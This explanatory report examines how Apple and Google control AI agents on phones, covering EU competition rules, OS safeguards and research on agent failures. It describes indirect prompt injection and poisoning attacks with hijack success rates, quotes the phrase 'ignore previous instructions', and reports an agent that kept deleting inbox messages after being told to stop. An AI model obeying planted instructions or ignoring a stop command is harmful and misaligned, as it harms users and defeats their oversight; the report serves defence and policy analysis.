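# Apple and Google as Gatekeepers for AI Agents on Phones: Safety Enforcement and Competition

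## What is a mobile gatekeeper, and why do AI agents depend on one?

A mobile gatekeeper is a company that controls how other businesses reach people through their phones. In most of the world, the gatekeepers are Apple, which makes the iPhone and its operating system, iOS, and Google, whose Android system runs on phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and many other manufacturers. An operating system is the software between a phone's hardware and its apps. It starts and stops programs, allocates memory and battery power, and controls which apps receive data from the microphone, camera or screen. Because Apple and Google write this software, they set the terms on which every app runs.

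Those terms strongly affect AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf, such as ordering food through an app. People use agents through AI assistants such as Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri or OpenAI's ChatGPT. A chatbot that only answers questions needs little from a phone beyond a keyboard, a display and an internet connection, but an agent does much of its work inside other companies' apps, which it can't access unless the operating system allows it. Apple and Google both sell their own assistants.

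### What one errand requires

In July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to open parts of Android to rival assistants. To do so, it had to work out what an agent needs when a user tells the phone, "Order my usual groceries." The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), a guide to the decision, sorts these needs into invocation, context, actions and resources.

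Invocation is how the user starts the agent. The quick ways on an Android phone are to hold down the home button or say "Hey Google". For the spoken command to work, the phone has to listen all day, even with the display off, without draining its battery. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) explains that a dedicated signal-processing chip does the listening and that Google had blocked other companies' wake words from using it. Someone who is cooking can call Gemini from across the kitchen, but has to dry their hands, unlock the phone and open an app to use a rival.

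Context is the information an agent needs to understand a request. An agent can't act on the word "usual" unless it can find out which supermarket the user buys from, what was in the last few baskets and when somebody will be home to take the delivery. That information sits in separate apps. Android has a central store on the phone, AppSearch, where apps can put data for an assistant to search all at once. According to Scott Morton, Google tied access to AppSearch to the role of default assistant, which only one app can hold at a time, so no rival could use it alongside Gemini. Context also includes what is currently on the screen and sensor readings, such as the phone's location.

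The agent can then act in two ways. If the supermarket's app offers a structured action, meaning a task that an app makes available to agents through a defined interface, the agent calls it. The European Commission's examples are "send a message" and "create a note"; a supermarket might offer "add to basket". If the app offers no suitable action, the agent can fall back on screen automation, which means controlling the app by reading its screen and imitating taps and typing. In a nearly identical errand described by the Commission, the agent opens the shopping-list app in a separate virtual window, reads the list, opens the supermarket's app and orders the items one by one while the user does something else. Android's tool for screen automation is called Computer Control, and Google has reserved it for its own services.

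Resources are the computing power and running time that a task uses. Some AI models run on the provider's servers and others on the phone itself, which shortens the wait, works without a connection and can keep personal data on the device. Android phones can run Gemini Nano, a small Google model, in this way. Running time matters just as much for a grocery order, because phones save power by suspending apps that aren't on screen, and an agent that stops when the screen turns off leaves the order unfinished.

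A company without this access can still offer an assistant as an ordinary app. Users can ask it for a shopping list, then order the items themselves. Scott Morton acknowledges this but expects such an app to fail because it cannot do what users will want most. Her forecast of demand for agents is reasonable, but she offers no measurements of how much business rivals have lost. The Commission's account establishes the narrower point that, on Android, the features that turn an assistant into an agent have been almost exclusively Gemini's.

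### Why apps cannot simply help themselves

Phones run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading or controlling other apps. Without sandboxes, a free game could read the messages in a banking app. A permission is a right to use a protected capability, such as the microphone. The user grants some permissions, and the system reserves others for software that Apple, Google or the phone's manufacturer has approved. The grocery agent is useful only if it can reach across several sandboxes, but software designed to steal from the user would need the same access.

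Apple and Google also control which apps reach the phone. Users find and install apps through an app store, and the platform owner inspects apps before and after they enter its store, a process called app review. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found in its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple's Mobile Platform* (2025) that apps written for iOS can reach iPhones in the UK only through Apple's store. Apple can therefore reject an agent from the store, or accept it and limit what it can do once installed.

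### Two systems, one phone each

Every phone comes with its operating system already installed. As the CMA's *Appendix A* to that investigation points out, a buyer therefore chooses the system by choosing the phone. The Commission puts Android at around 60% of mobile users in the EU. Nearly all the rest have iPhones.

Figures for other places depend on whether they count phones in use or phones sold. *Android vs iOS Market Share* (2026), a guide from the app builder MobiLoud, reports usage estimates from StatCounter, which counts website visits. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) covers sales.

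| Measure | Place | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile web traffic, January to September 2026 | Europe | 60.8% | 39.0% | not listed | MobiLoud |
| Mobile web traffic, January to September 2026 | World | 68.5% | 31.3% | not listed | MobiLoud |
| Mobile web traffic, January to September 2026 | US | 40.1% | 59.8% | not listed | MobiLoud |
| Smartphone sales, July to September 2026 | World | 74% | 21% | 5% | Counterpoint Research |
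| Smartphone sales, July to September 2026 | US | 46% | 54% | not listed | Counterpoint Research |
| Smartphone sales, July to September 2026 | China | 60% | 18% | 22% | Counterpoint Research |

Usage is a better guide than sales to who controls access, because sales swing with Apple's launches. The iPhone took 69% of US sales in the last quarter of 2025 and 51% in the second quarter of 2026. StatCounter's method has known weaknesses, since the websites it covers may not be typical and ad blockers hide some people from the count. The CMA compared StatCounter's UK figures with the companies' own data and found them broadly similar. China is the exception to the two-company pattern, because Huawei's HarmonyOS has more than a fifth of sales there.

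Apple is unavoidable despite its share of only 39% because people "single-home", an economist's term for using only one supplier of a service at a time. Most people carry one phone and will use only an assistant that works on it. A company that wants to serve iPhone owners must therefore go through Apple, however well it does on Android. The same is true of Google and Android owners.

People seldom switch between iPhone and Android, so a gatekeeper that keeps good agents out is less likely to lose customers. The CMA (2025) concluded that UK users are unlikely to switch. In the US, 87% of iPhone buyers in early 2026 were replacing an older iPhone and 12% came from Android, according to figures from the research firm CIRP cited by MobiLoud. App developers who gave evidence to the CMA regarded both platforms as "must-have", and none said it would give priority to a third.

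Popular phone systems have collapsed before. Nokia's Symbian had 35% of the world's smartphone use in 2009 and 1% by 2015, and BlackBerry's system went from 37% of UK use in 2011 to nothing. A capable enough agent might tempt people to change phones, and Scott Morton thinks Apple could lose customers in Europe if Android phones offer a better choice of assistants. The CMA considered this possibility in October 2025 and saw no sign that AI or any other development would end Apple's market power within five years. AI has advanced quickly since then, but the shares in the table show no third system becoming established outside China.

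Apple and Google are also less independent of each other in AI than in phones. In January 2026 they announced a partnership to build Apple's next AI models, the ones behind Siri, on Google's Gemini. Scott Morton wants regulators to investigate the partnership because rival AI companies could have to compete with a version of Google's technology preinstalled on both iPhones and Android phones.

### Rules after the event and rules in advance

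Governments can apply two kinds of law to a company in this position. Antitrust law works case by case, after the conduct has occurred. An authority must investigate the conduct, show that a company with market power has harmed competition, and defend its finding in court, which can take years. PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026) reports that the EU's Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine on Google over its past Android practices on 2 July 2026. A lower EU court had ruled on the same case almost four years earlier, in September 2022. Scott Morton estimates that remedies can take a decade, and worries that the market for AI assistants could "tip" well before then. A market tips when one company's lead starts to reinforce itself, in this case because an assistant with more users learns more from them and improves faster.

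The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law of 2022, instead sets duties in advance for companies that the European Commission has formally designated as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper provides a "core platform service", such as an operating system, an app store or a search engine, on which large numbers of European users and businesses depend. The duties apply to the services listed in the designation decision. The Commission designated Android, the Google Play store and several other Google services on 6 September 2023, and Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission has also designated Apple's iOS. After designation, the Commission has to show only that a company did not do what the law requires, not that the practice harmed competition.

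The term varies by country. In October 2025, the CMA gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation, but the status brings no duties until the CMA imposes them one at a time.

Article 6(7) of the DMA contains the key duty for AI agents. It requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access, called interoperability, to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The European Commission explains that a gatekeeper may still take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. Much of the dispute over AI agents is about how far this integrity exception reaches.

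The Commission can enforce the DMA with fines. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million in two decisions, one about Google Search and one about the Play store (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It can also issue a specification decision, which specifies how a gatekeeper must meet a duty without finding a breach or imposing a fine. The July 2026 decision on Android and AI was of this kind. It is just as binding, and Google is contesting it in court, as Sood reported in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026). Apple has cited the DMA as its reason for withholding its new Siri from iPhones in the EU.

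### The rule-maker sells an agent

The operating system is an attractive place to enforce safety rules because its rules can cover every agent on the phone, whereas a safeguard in ChatGPT or a supermarket's app protects only the people who use that app. If the operating system required every agent to ask the user before paying, for example, the rule would cover Gemini, ChatGPT and agents from little-known developers. But the company that would write these rules earns money from its own agent, and each restriction on rivals makes that agent look better by comparison.

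Apple (2026) argued in a May response to the Commission's draft measures for Android that the operating system is "the only layer capable of enforcing system-wide safeguards". The system can pass each app only the content that the app needs, and it can take images of the screen inside protected processes and leave out sensitive screens. Apple thinks this matters more for agents than for other apps because an agent can be turned against its user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a product description in a supermarket's app might contain a line telling the agent to change the delivery address. This can happen even if the agent's developer is honest, so some of the protection has to sit outside the agent. Apple's list of what attackers want most is also similar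 to the Commission's list of what agents need: an open microphone, the contents of the screen, control across apps and privileged system resources.

The European Commission believes real competition can develop only if other companies can offer an assistant as powerful as Google's, and for that they need access to Android "on par with that of Google's own AI services". Gemini already reads screens and operates apps on Android phones, so Google evidently considers such access safe enough for its own assistant. If rivals get less access, people may choose Gemini because of that advantage, even where another agent is the better product.

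Apple replies that opening a microphone or a screen to any developer who asks is a different risk from opening it to one accountable company. It adds that the owner of an operating system has an incentive to look after users that app developers lack. The concern about how many companies get access is serious, and the Commission's final decision lets Google set entry conditions for some of the most sensitive features. The argument about incentives is weaker, because the same owner gains when other companies' assistants work badly. Apple also has a stake in the outcome because iOS falls under the same article, although the draft measures applied only to Google, as Apple acknowledged.

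The two positions, one on where safeguards should sit and the other on whom they should bind, are partly compatible. A rule that every agent, including Gemini, must ask the user before paying would satisfy both. They conflict over a rule that allows only the platform owner's agent to pay. Under the DMA, Google or Apple could keep such a rule only by showing that no less restrictive measure would protect the system.

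## How can an operating system limit what an agent does?

An operating system can enforce a rule such as "ask before paying" only if it can detect that a payment is about to happen, which depends on how the agent acts. In late 2026, agents on iOS 27 and Android 17 could act through five routes, listed roughly from least to most powerful: functions in the agent's own app, structured actions in other apps, Android's accessibility service, screen automation, and privileges reserved for the system.

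### Inside the agent's own app

An agent needs no special access to use functions that its developer built into the same app. On Android, an app can always call the functions it declares itself, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. On the iPhone, a developer can build an agent with Apple's Foundation Models framework, which supplies a language model that can call "tools", or code that performs actions in the app. Rival assistants could use functions in their own apps this way on both systems.

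The operating system can limit what an agent inside an app can access. It can refuse permission to use the microphone or the calendar, and the sandbox keeps the agent out of other apps. The developer decides what the agent can do inside the app. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 training session for developers, describes an invented app for tea lovers whose agent can order tea. Apple's framework can run a check before every tool call, but the developer has to write it. In the example, if the user declines the order, the check returns an error and the tool never runs.

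### Structured actions

On iOS, developers use App Intents to describe what their apps can do. An intent is one action, such as sending a message, together with the details it needs. To make an intent available to the new Siri, the developer fits it to an app schema, a template Apple has written for a common kind of action. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (Niemeyer, 2026) explains that the schema defines what the action does and which details Siri should expect. Some schemas must be used in pairs. An app that lets Siri send messages must also let it draft them, so that Siri has a draft to show the user for confirmation. Apple's programming tool will not build the app otherwise.

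Each schema also carries a risk label. The schema for deleting photos, for example, is labeled destructive. When Siri's model picks an action, iOS combines the label with the current state of the system to estimate the risk. If the risk is high, iOS asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, the app's code never runs. The label alone isn't enough because even an action that looks harmless, such as setting a timer, can be used in an attack. In Apple's example, an attacker who controls the text attached to a timer can plant instructions that Siri reads later when the user asks for a list of timers. iOS may therefore ask for confirmation of the same action in one situation and not in another. Schemas also determine whether the user must unlock the phone first, and a developer can make that requirement stricter but not weaker.

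The list of schemas limits what Siri can do. Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 areas in which Siri can work with apps, including mail, maps, messages and reminders, but none covers shopping or payment. At a question session during the company's 2026 developer conference, engineers from Apple (2026) suggested that shops and food-ordering apps use the general search schema instead. Siri then opens the app at the search results, and the user completes the order there. Developers can also attach fixed spoken phrases to their own actions, but the new Siri's more flexible features require a schema.

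In late 2026, assistants that compete with Apple's could not call other apps' intents. When a developer asked whether an app could direct other apps, Apple's engineers pointed to Apple's "system orchestrator" and said that the content that apps index is available "to the system and to the system alone". Apple has proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would pass on rivals' requests.

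Android's version is called AppFunctions. A developer lists an app's functions in a file, and Android adds them to an index. An agent searches the index, checks that a function is switched on, and calls it with the details filled in. In Google's reminder example, the details are a title, a time and a place, each with a declared type.

Google mainly controls which agents may call an app's functions. An agent needs a permission that Android grants "only to authorized system assistants", so an assistant that the user installs from the store can't get it. Developers who want Gemini to use their functions must also register their apps with Google, which was still running this as a preview. Google's reference pages describe nothing like Apple's risk evaluation. According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, from Android 17 apps no longer receive the identity of the agent calling them. Google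 wants functions to behave the same way for every caller. The change makes it harder for an app to favour one assistant, but the app can no longer record which agent did what.

### The accessibility service

Android's accessibility service exists for people who can't use a touchscreen in the usual way. A screen reader needs the text on every button, so Google lets a service request the content of the active window as a tree of windows and interface elements. Criminals have also abused the service. Apple cites SharkBot, malware that used it to read other apps, intercept login codes and fill in bank transfers.

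The user grants this access by turning the service on in the phone's settings. In late 2026, the service was the only way for an assistant installed by the user to access other Android apps without a system privilege. Google requires apps in its store to declare and disclose such use. Apple describes the interface as specific to Android, so iPhone apps can't get outside their sandbox this way.

Google has responded to the abuse by blocking whole categories of app in Advanced Protection, an optional hardened mode for Android. With the mode on, Android 17 denies the accessibility service to every app that isn't an accessibility tool. The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026) reports that only screen readers, switch-based input, voice-based input and Braille programs qualify. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* notes that automation tools and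 launchers lose functions. Because the block depends on the type of app and not on what it does, a legitimate agent would lose access along with the malware.

### Screen automation through Computer Control

Computer Control is a narrower way to operate other apps. Google's *Android Computer Control* explains that an assistant must request a session and name up to six apps. Android shows the user a permission dialog the first time the assistant tries to operate an app, then runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots and sends back taps, swipes and text. Only one session can run at a time. Android can therefore identify the assistant, the apps and the time of every tap, and it can refuse an app or end the session. The supermarket app's developer doesn't have to do anything to support this, so Android has no description of what the app's buttons do.

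Only an assistant that the manufacturer installed before selling the phone can hold the necessary permission. Google has reserved the tool for its own services, so a manufacturer cannot choose a rival's assistant to use it. When the permission first appeared in a test version of Android, 9to5Google found that the only app listed for it was the Google app, which runs Gemini. Gemini's own use of the permission was still at an early stage. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists the feature as available to adults in the US and Korea, in English, on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones.

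Preinstallation is a weak test of safety. It shows that a manufacturer has accepted the assistant and can be held responsible for it. But a careful, well-tested agent fails the test if its developer has no deal with a manufacturer.

### Privileges reserved for the system

Operating systems reserve the greatest powers for software that the platform owner or the manufacturer treats as part of the phone. These powers include listening for a wake word all day, changing settings such as Bluetooth, and running in the background with fewer restrictions than ordinary apps. Android also reserves privileges for many functions unrelated to AI. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android roles*, for example, only system apps can hold the role that puts a phone's screen on a car's display, and only the manufacturer can grant it.

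User-installed assistants had almost none of these privileges in late 2026. Apple made one exception in Japan, where the iPhone's side button can launch another company's voice assistant. That makes the assistant quicker to start but gives it no control over other apps. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) found code suggesting that reserved powers could soon grow to let trusted apps see and operate the screen while the phone is locked.

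Android can withhold a privilege from ChatGPT without OpenAI's consent, but Google develops both Android and Gemini, so it can lift a limit on Gemini whenever it wants.

### One grocery order by two routes

Suppose that a supermarket's Android app offers three functions: show the last order, add to basket and place an order. The supermarket is invented, but the calls work as they do in AppFunctions. When the user says "Order my usual groceries", the order could go through like this:

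1. Gemini searches Android's index and finds the supermarket's functions. Android checks that Gemini has permission to call them. It could also hide any app that the user has closed to agents.
2. Gemini calls "show the last order" and receives a list of items. Android could allow this and still refuse a function that reads saved payment cards, because the two are separate.
3. Gemini calls "add to basket" for each item, with a product and a quantity. Android could stop a call for 100 cartons of milk.
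4. Gemini calls "place an order" with a total of €64 and a delivery address. Android could show both in a dialog of its own and wait for the user to agree. It could skip the dialog for small amounts, or insist on it whenever the address is new.
5. Android could log each function with its details. Every call comes with a cancellation signal, so a stop button could reach the app in the middle of a task, though it can't undo an order that the supermarket has already accepted.

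With screen automation, the same order looks quite different:

1. Gemini requests a session with the supermarket's app. Android checks Gemini's permission and asks the user whether Gemini may operate that app.
2. Android opens the app on the virtual display, and Gemini takes a screenshot to find the last order. The picture may also include the user's name, address and other purchases. Android could withhold a screen that it recognises as sensitive, but it can't easily hand over only the shopping list.
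3. Gemini's model works out where to tap, and Android delivers the tap. This repeats for every item. Android can make sure that each tap lands in an app the user has approved.
4. At the checkout, "place order" is one more tap. Gemini is designed to pause here and have the user enter payment details or complete the purchase. The pause depends on Gemini recognising the page, and Google warns that Gemini might buy something without permission.
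5. The user can watch the task, take over or stop it. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes a notification that stays visible throughout, and a planned 24-hour history of which assistants were active and which apps they used. That history would show that Gemini had opened the supermarket's app, but not that it had spent €64.

The payment step shows why structured actions are easier to police than taps. A call to place an order for €64 includes the type of action and the amount, so a rule can refer to both, whereas a tap includes only a position. *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use* describes a system in which the model gives positions on a grid numbered from 0 to 999 in each direction. A tap at the same point might add bananas to the basket on one screen and pay for them on the next. To tell these apart, Android would have to interpret the screen, by reading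 the button's label or running a second model on the image. Either method can fail when an app changes its layout or words a button misleadingly.

Apple argues that imitated taps make malicious commands indistinguishable from the user's own activity. That may be true for the app that receives them. But Android delivers Computer Control's taps through a session it opened for a particular assistant, so it can tell which assistant sent them, though not for what purpose.

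Structured actions also have weaknesses. The system checks what an app declares, so a careless or dishonest app could place an order when an agent calls "add to basket". The details can also be wrong even when the action is right. Apple calls it "action poisoning" when an attacker changes which action the agent takes, and "data poisoning" when the attacker changes the details. A rule about types of action can catch an unexpected deletion, but the system has to examine the address to catch groceries being sent to a stranger's house. The risk evaluation Apple describes considers the type of action and the state of the system. An operating system could use structured actions to enforce a spending limit, but neither company's published design includes one.

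### Prompts, exclusions and off switches

Confirmation prompts work only if the user can trust what is on the screen. Malware can draw a fake window over a real one, a trick called an overlay attack. Apple points out that iOS does not let apps draw over each other. Android lets apps do this with the user's permission and, by default, blocks touches that pass through an untrusted overlay.

The two systems also differ in which software controls when the user is asked to approve an action. iOS controls this for Siri's actions. With Computer Control, Android asks the user whether an assistant may operate an app at all, but the assistant determines whether to ask about a particular purchase or message. Users can set Gemini's permission to always allow, ask every time or never allow. Under the always-allow setting, most of the remaining prompts come from Gemini itself. If Google gave rivals the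 same tool without changing this design, users' protection during purchases would depend on how carefully each company had built its assistant.

The system can also keep agents out of certain parts of the phone. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says that Android prevents automation inside work profiles, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data. Apple's idea of excluding only sensitive screens is a narrower version of this safeguard. Exclusion is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, but it also makes the agent less useful. For example, if an agent can't see the checkout screen, the user has to come back to pay and finish the order.

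Limits on background activity restrict how long an agent can work unwatched. Crosley's *App Intents in iOS 27* reports that an intent running in the background used to have 30 seconds, and that iOS 27 lets it request more time. Apple's engineers also said that iOS may slow background requests to the on-device model when the phone is under heavy load. Because these limits protect the battery and the phone's speed, they are a crude safety tool that can interrupt a long, harmless grocery order and still leave enough time to delete a photo album.

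An operating system can limit where data goes by processing it on the device. Google handles some of the most sensitive information, such as the data behind Gemini's unprompted suggestions, in an isolated part of Android called Private Compute Core. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reports that Google has begun to log the data that leaves Private Compute Core. The same beta added a settings page for agents that can read information or act in apps. Keeping data on the phone protects privacy, but an agent whose model runs locally can still order the wrong thing because it misreads a page or follows an instruction hidden in it.

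The bluntest control is to switch agents off. Users can do this in their settings, and administrators can remotely disable AI automation entirely on phones that their company manages. The administrators' switch stops every agent. To deal with one compromised agent, a platform owner would need a more selective control, such as withdrawing that agent's permission.

### What the phone cannot observe

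When an agent's model runs in the cloud, the phone's operating system can't inspect much of the agent's work. Schmid's *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* presents a short program that sends a task to Google's model over the internet, receives an action, converts its position into pixels and performs the tap on the phone. The program repeats this cycle until the model reports that it has finished. It controls the phone through a tool for developers, but any assistant with a cloud model similarly does its reasoning on a server and sends the resulting actions to the phone. Android can't determine whether the model chose a product because the user buys it every week or because of a hidden instruction in the product description.

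This gap is wider for rivals' agents than for the platform owner's. Apple advises developers to remove personal data from the text a model receives, and to mark outside content as untrusted so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it. Apple used some of these techniques in designing Siri, where it controls both the phone's software and what goes into the model's prompt. If another company's assistant ran on that company's servers, iOS could still filter the data before handing it over, but it couldn't detect what else the company had added to the prompt or whether the marking affected the model.

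Apple and Google can therefore check their own agents more thoroughly than anyone else's. This gives them a reason to be cautious about rivals' agents, though it isn't evidence that those agents are more dangerous. The imbalance also makes a common rule most useful at the moment an agent acts, because the operating system can then apply the same test to every agent without knowing how its model reached the decision.

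Some agents don't need the phone to carry out an action. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers they can also connect their servers directly to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Google's separate Gemini Agent carries out tasks in a web browser. If the supermarket accepted orders by either method, an agent could buy the groceries without opening the supermarket's app, and Android would have no payment call to check or tap to record. Any confirmation would have to come from the agent's provider, the supermarket or the company that handles the payment.

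## What goes wrong when agents operate phones, and do system controls and consent stop it?

An agent ordering groceries can go wrong in several ways. It may misread the request and buy twelve cartons of milk instead of two. An attacker may hijack it through an indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a product review. Or the company behind the agent may abuse its access by collecting whatever messages appear on the screen while the agent works. The harm comes from the agent's own mistake in the first case, an outsider in the second, and a company the user chose to trust in the third, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

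### Misread requests

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no software outside the model enforced it.

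It is easier to measure how often phone agents fail than how often their failures do harm. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model 142 everyday tasks on an Android phone, with no attacker involved. It completed 89. The other 53 would include tasks left unfinished, which are a nuisance, and tasks done wrongly, which could cost the user money. Vague requests, such as "Order my usual groceries", add to the problem. *AndroidReality* (2026), a framework for testing phone agents under imperfect conditions, cites earlier research in which agents failed because the rules of a task were underspecified.

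### Hijacked agents

A phone agent rereads the screen at every step, as *Not an A11y* (2026) explains, so planted text can reach it at any point in a task. An attacker can plant the text in an email, a social media post or a web page that the agent is likely to read, without breaking into the phone.

To measure how often this works, Chen and colleagues planted instructions in content an agent would come across during ordinary tasks in 13 Android apps, including mail, messages, a calendar and a shop. Each of their 142 tasks has a defined harm, such as a private document reaching the attacker. Software checked the final state of the phone for that harm, and a language model judged the unclear cases. A human expert reviewed 76 such cases and agreed with the model on 70.

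An attack counted as successful if the agent carried it out or began to. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent broke down before it reached the planted text.

| Agent's model | Runs that reached the attack, out of 142 | Attack succeeded | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2% | 43.2% |
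| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4% | 47.2% |

The last two models, which specialise in operating screens, look safest, but they also failed most often before reaching the attack. Each agent ran each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little. Gemini 3 Pro stands out more clearly, because it got furthest into the tasks and was also the easiest to hijack. When the smaller Gemini 3 Flash reasoned before acting, attacks succeeded more often, 57.9% of the time instead of 51.2%.

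Most of the errands that attackers derailed with Qwen3.5 would have failed anyway, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent stuck on a difficult task takes the planted instruction as a shortcut. Planted instructions worked well in emails and text messages against all four general-purpose models, and worked worst in data from external tools. Attacks cut the number of tasks Qwen3.5 completed from 59 to 35 when the agent could use only the screen, but only from 15 to 14 when it could also call tools. Just 22 tasks included tools, but the result supports using structured actions, because it is harder for an attacker to pass off data in a fixed format as an instruction.

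These agents had little protection, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left safety instructions out of the prompt and the agents needed no approval before acting. Google, by contrast, designed Gemini to pause at the checkout. In other respects the test may have been too easy on the agents. It left out fake notifications, pop-ups and overlays, which the 110 tasks in *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) cover. In *MobileProbe* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues also succeeded more often when they adapted the planted text to each agent's route than when they used attacks that people had written in advance.

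The general-purpose models in the table date from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did much better in a simpler test. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) tested attempts to redirect an agent's action to an attacker's target, and Sonnet 5.5 chose that target in none of 59 trials. Two Gemini models also never chose it, in 49 trials each. But neither did GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, in 50 and 49 trials, and both came out before any of the general-purpose models in the table, so the easier test probably explains much of the difference. Zero in 59 trials is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would be far too high for an agent that reads strangers' emails every day.

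### Checks outside the model

Chen and colleagues also tried two defences on Qwen3.5. The first was a warning in the prompt that content in apps is untrusted. The second added a scanner for injected instructions and a check before each action for unauthorised recipients, risky operations and steps beyond the task.

The warning alone reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0%, and the full set of checks reduced it to 35.7%. The scanner was good at catching blunt commands such as "ignore previous instructions", but many of the planted instructions looked like ordinary app content. The agent safely completed 57 tasks with the full set and 58 with no defence. The number of tasks in which it resisted the attack and then got stuck rose from 2 to 24, so the defence mostly replaced successful attacks with unfinished tasks. Every task contained an attack, so the results don't show how often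 the checks would interrupt ordinary tasks.

Ahn and Lee built their defence into a modified version of Android that records which apps an agent has read from in the last 60 seconds. If any of those apps is untrusted, Android blocks consequential actions, such as sending a message, unless the user has confirmed them. They tested it with small open models that are easy to hijack, so they could see whether the block holds when the model fails.

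| Defence | Study | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work that went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chen and colleagues | 64 of 124 | 58 of 124 tasks |
| Warning in the prompt | Chen and colleagues | 47 of 127 | 60 of 127 tasks |
| Warning, scanner and action check | Chen and colleagues | 45 of 126 | 57 of 126 tasks |
| None | Ahn and Lee | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 messages |
| Source check, no user approval | Ahn and Lee | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 messages |
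| Source check, approval for legitimate messages | Ahn and Lee | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 messages |

The source check stopped every attack, even though the model had chosen the attacker's target each time. Without approval, it also stopped every legitimate message that the agent tried to send after reading untrusted content. It also flagged a harmless task that came too soon after another one. In the last row, the test software supplied both the record of sources and the approval, so no person made a decision. The source check is therefore a confirmation prompt that Android skips when the agent has read only trusted apps, and its value depends on how people answer it.

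Android couldn't avoid the prompts by barring agents from using any outside content in their actions, because ordinary tasks depend on it. An agent asked to order the usual groceries, for example, has to look up what they are. Ahn and Lee examined AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, and looked for sensitive details such as recipients, amounts and account numbers. Under a narrow definition of "sensitive", 44% of these details appeared only in the content available to the agent and not in the user's request, and under a broader definition, 54% did.

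Ahn and Lee therefore require an action to meet two separate conditions:

Allow(a) = SourceEligible(a) ∧ TaskAuthorized(a)

Here *a* is the action and ∧ means "and". The data in the action must come from an approved source, and the user must have authorised the action itself, including its recipient. For example, the supermarket's app may be an approved source for prices, but the user would still have to authorise a new delivery address that appears in it.

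Android can't easily check the source of web content. Its accessibility data identifies the app that displayed a piece of text, but in the researchers' tests it did not identify the web page that supplied the text. An advertisement inside a trusted app can therefore be mistaken for the app's own content. A second prototype by Ahn and Lee uses a modified browser to provide the missing information. It allowed content from an approved page and blocked matching content from an unapproved one, though each case was tested only once, with simulated user approval.

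To check whether the user authorised an action, researchers have turned to least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) applies this to phone agents by giving them only the permissions each task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. An agent buying groceries could access only the supermarket's app, so a planted instruction to forward an email would fail even if the model tried to follow it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the approach is feasible for agents in general, because software can work out the permissions from the text of each task.

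The approach is also most fragile at that step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no developer to write its access policy, only a user who makes a request in everyday language and may know nothing about security. Software that infers permissions from the request can misread it just as the agent can. An attacker who only wants the agent to choose a more expensive brand needs no permissions beyond those for the shopping itself.

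### Is the user's consent enough?

Apple argued in its May response to the Commission's draft that consent can't be relied on this heavily. One tap on "Allow", it said, could give an app continuous audio, the live contents of the screen and control of other apps. The user would have to foresee how those permissions combine and what the developer might later do with them, and a screen that explained it all would be too long to read. Apple also objected that developers could word the request themselves and show it inside their own apps, and that some of the risk would fall on people who hadn't consented, such as the user's contacts.

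The European Commission's final decision relies on explicit consent for access to every feature. For five sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may also require assistants to meet security conditions. One condition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Apple exaggerated when it said the draft reduced protection to consent alone, because the draft also allowed some vetting by independent third parties, as Apple's response acknowledges. Apple's objection is stronger for continuous data from the microphone, camera and screen. Access to that data is not among the five features, so protection depends more on the user's decision.

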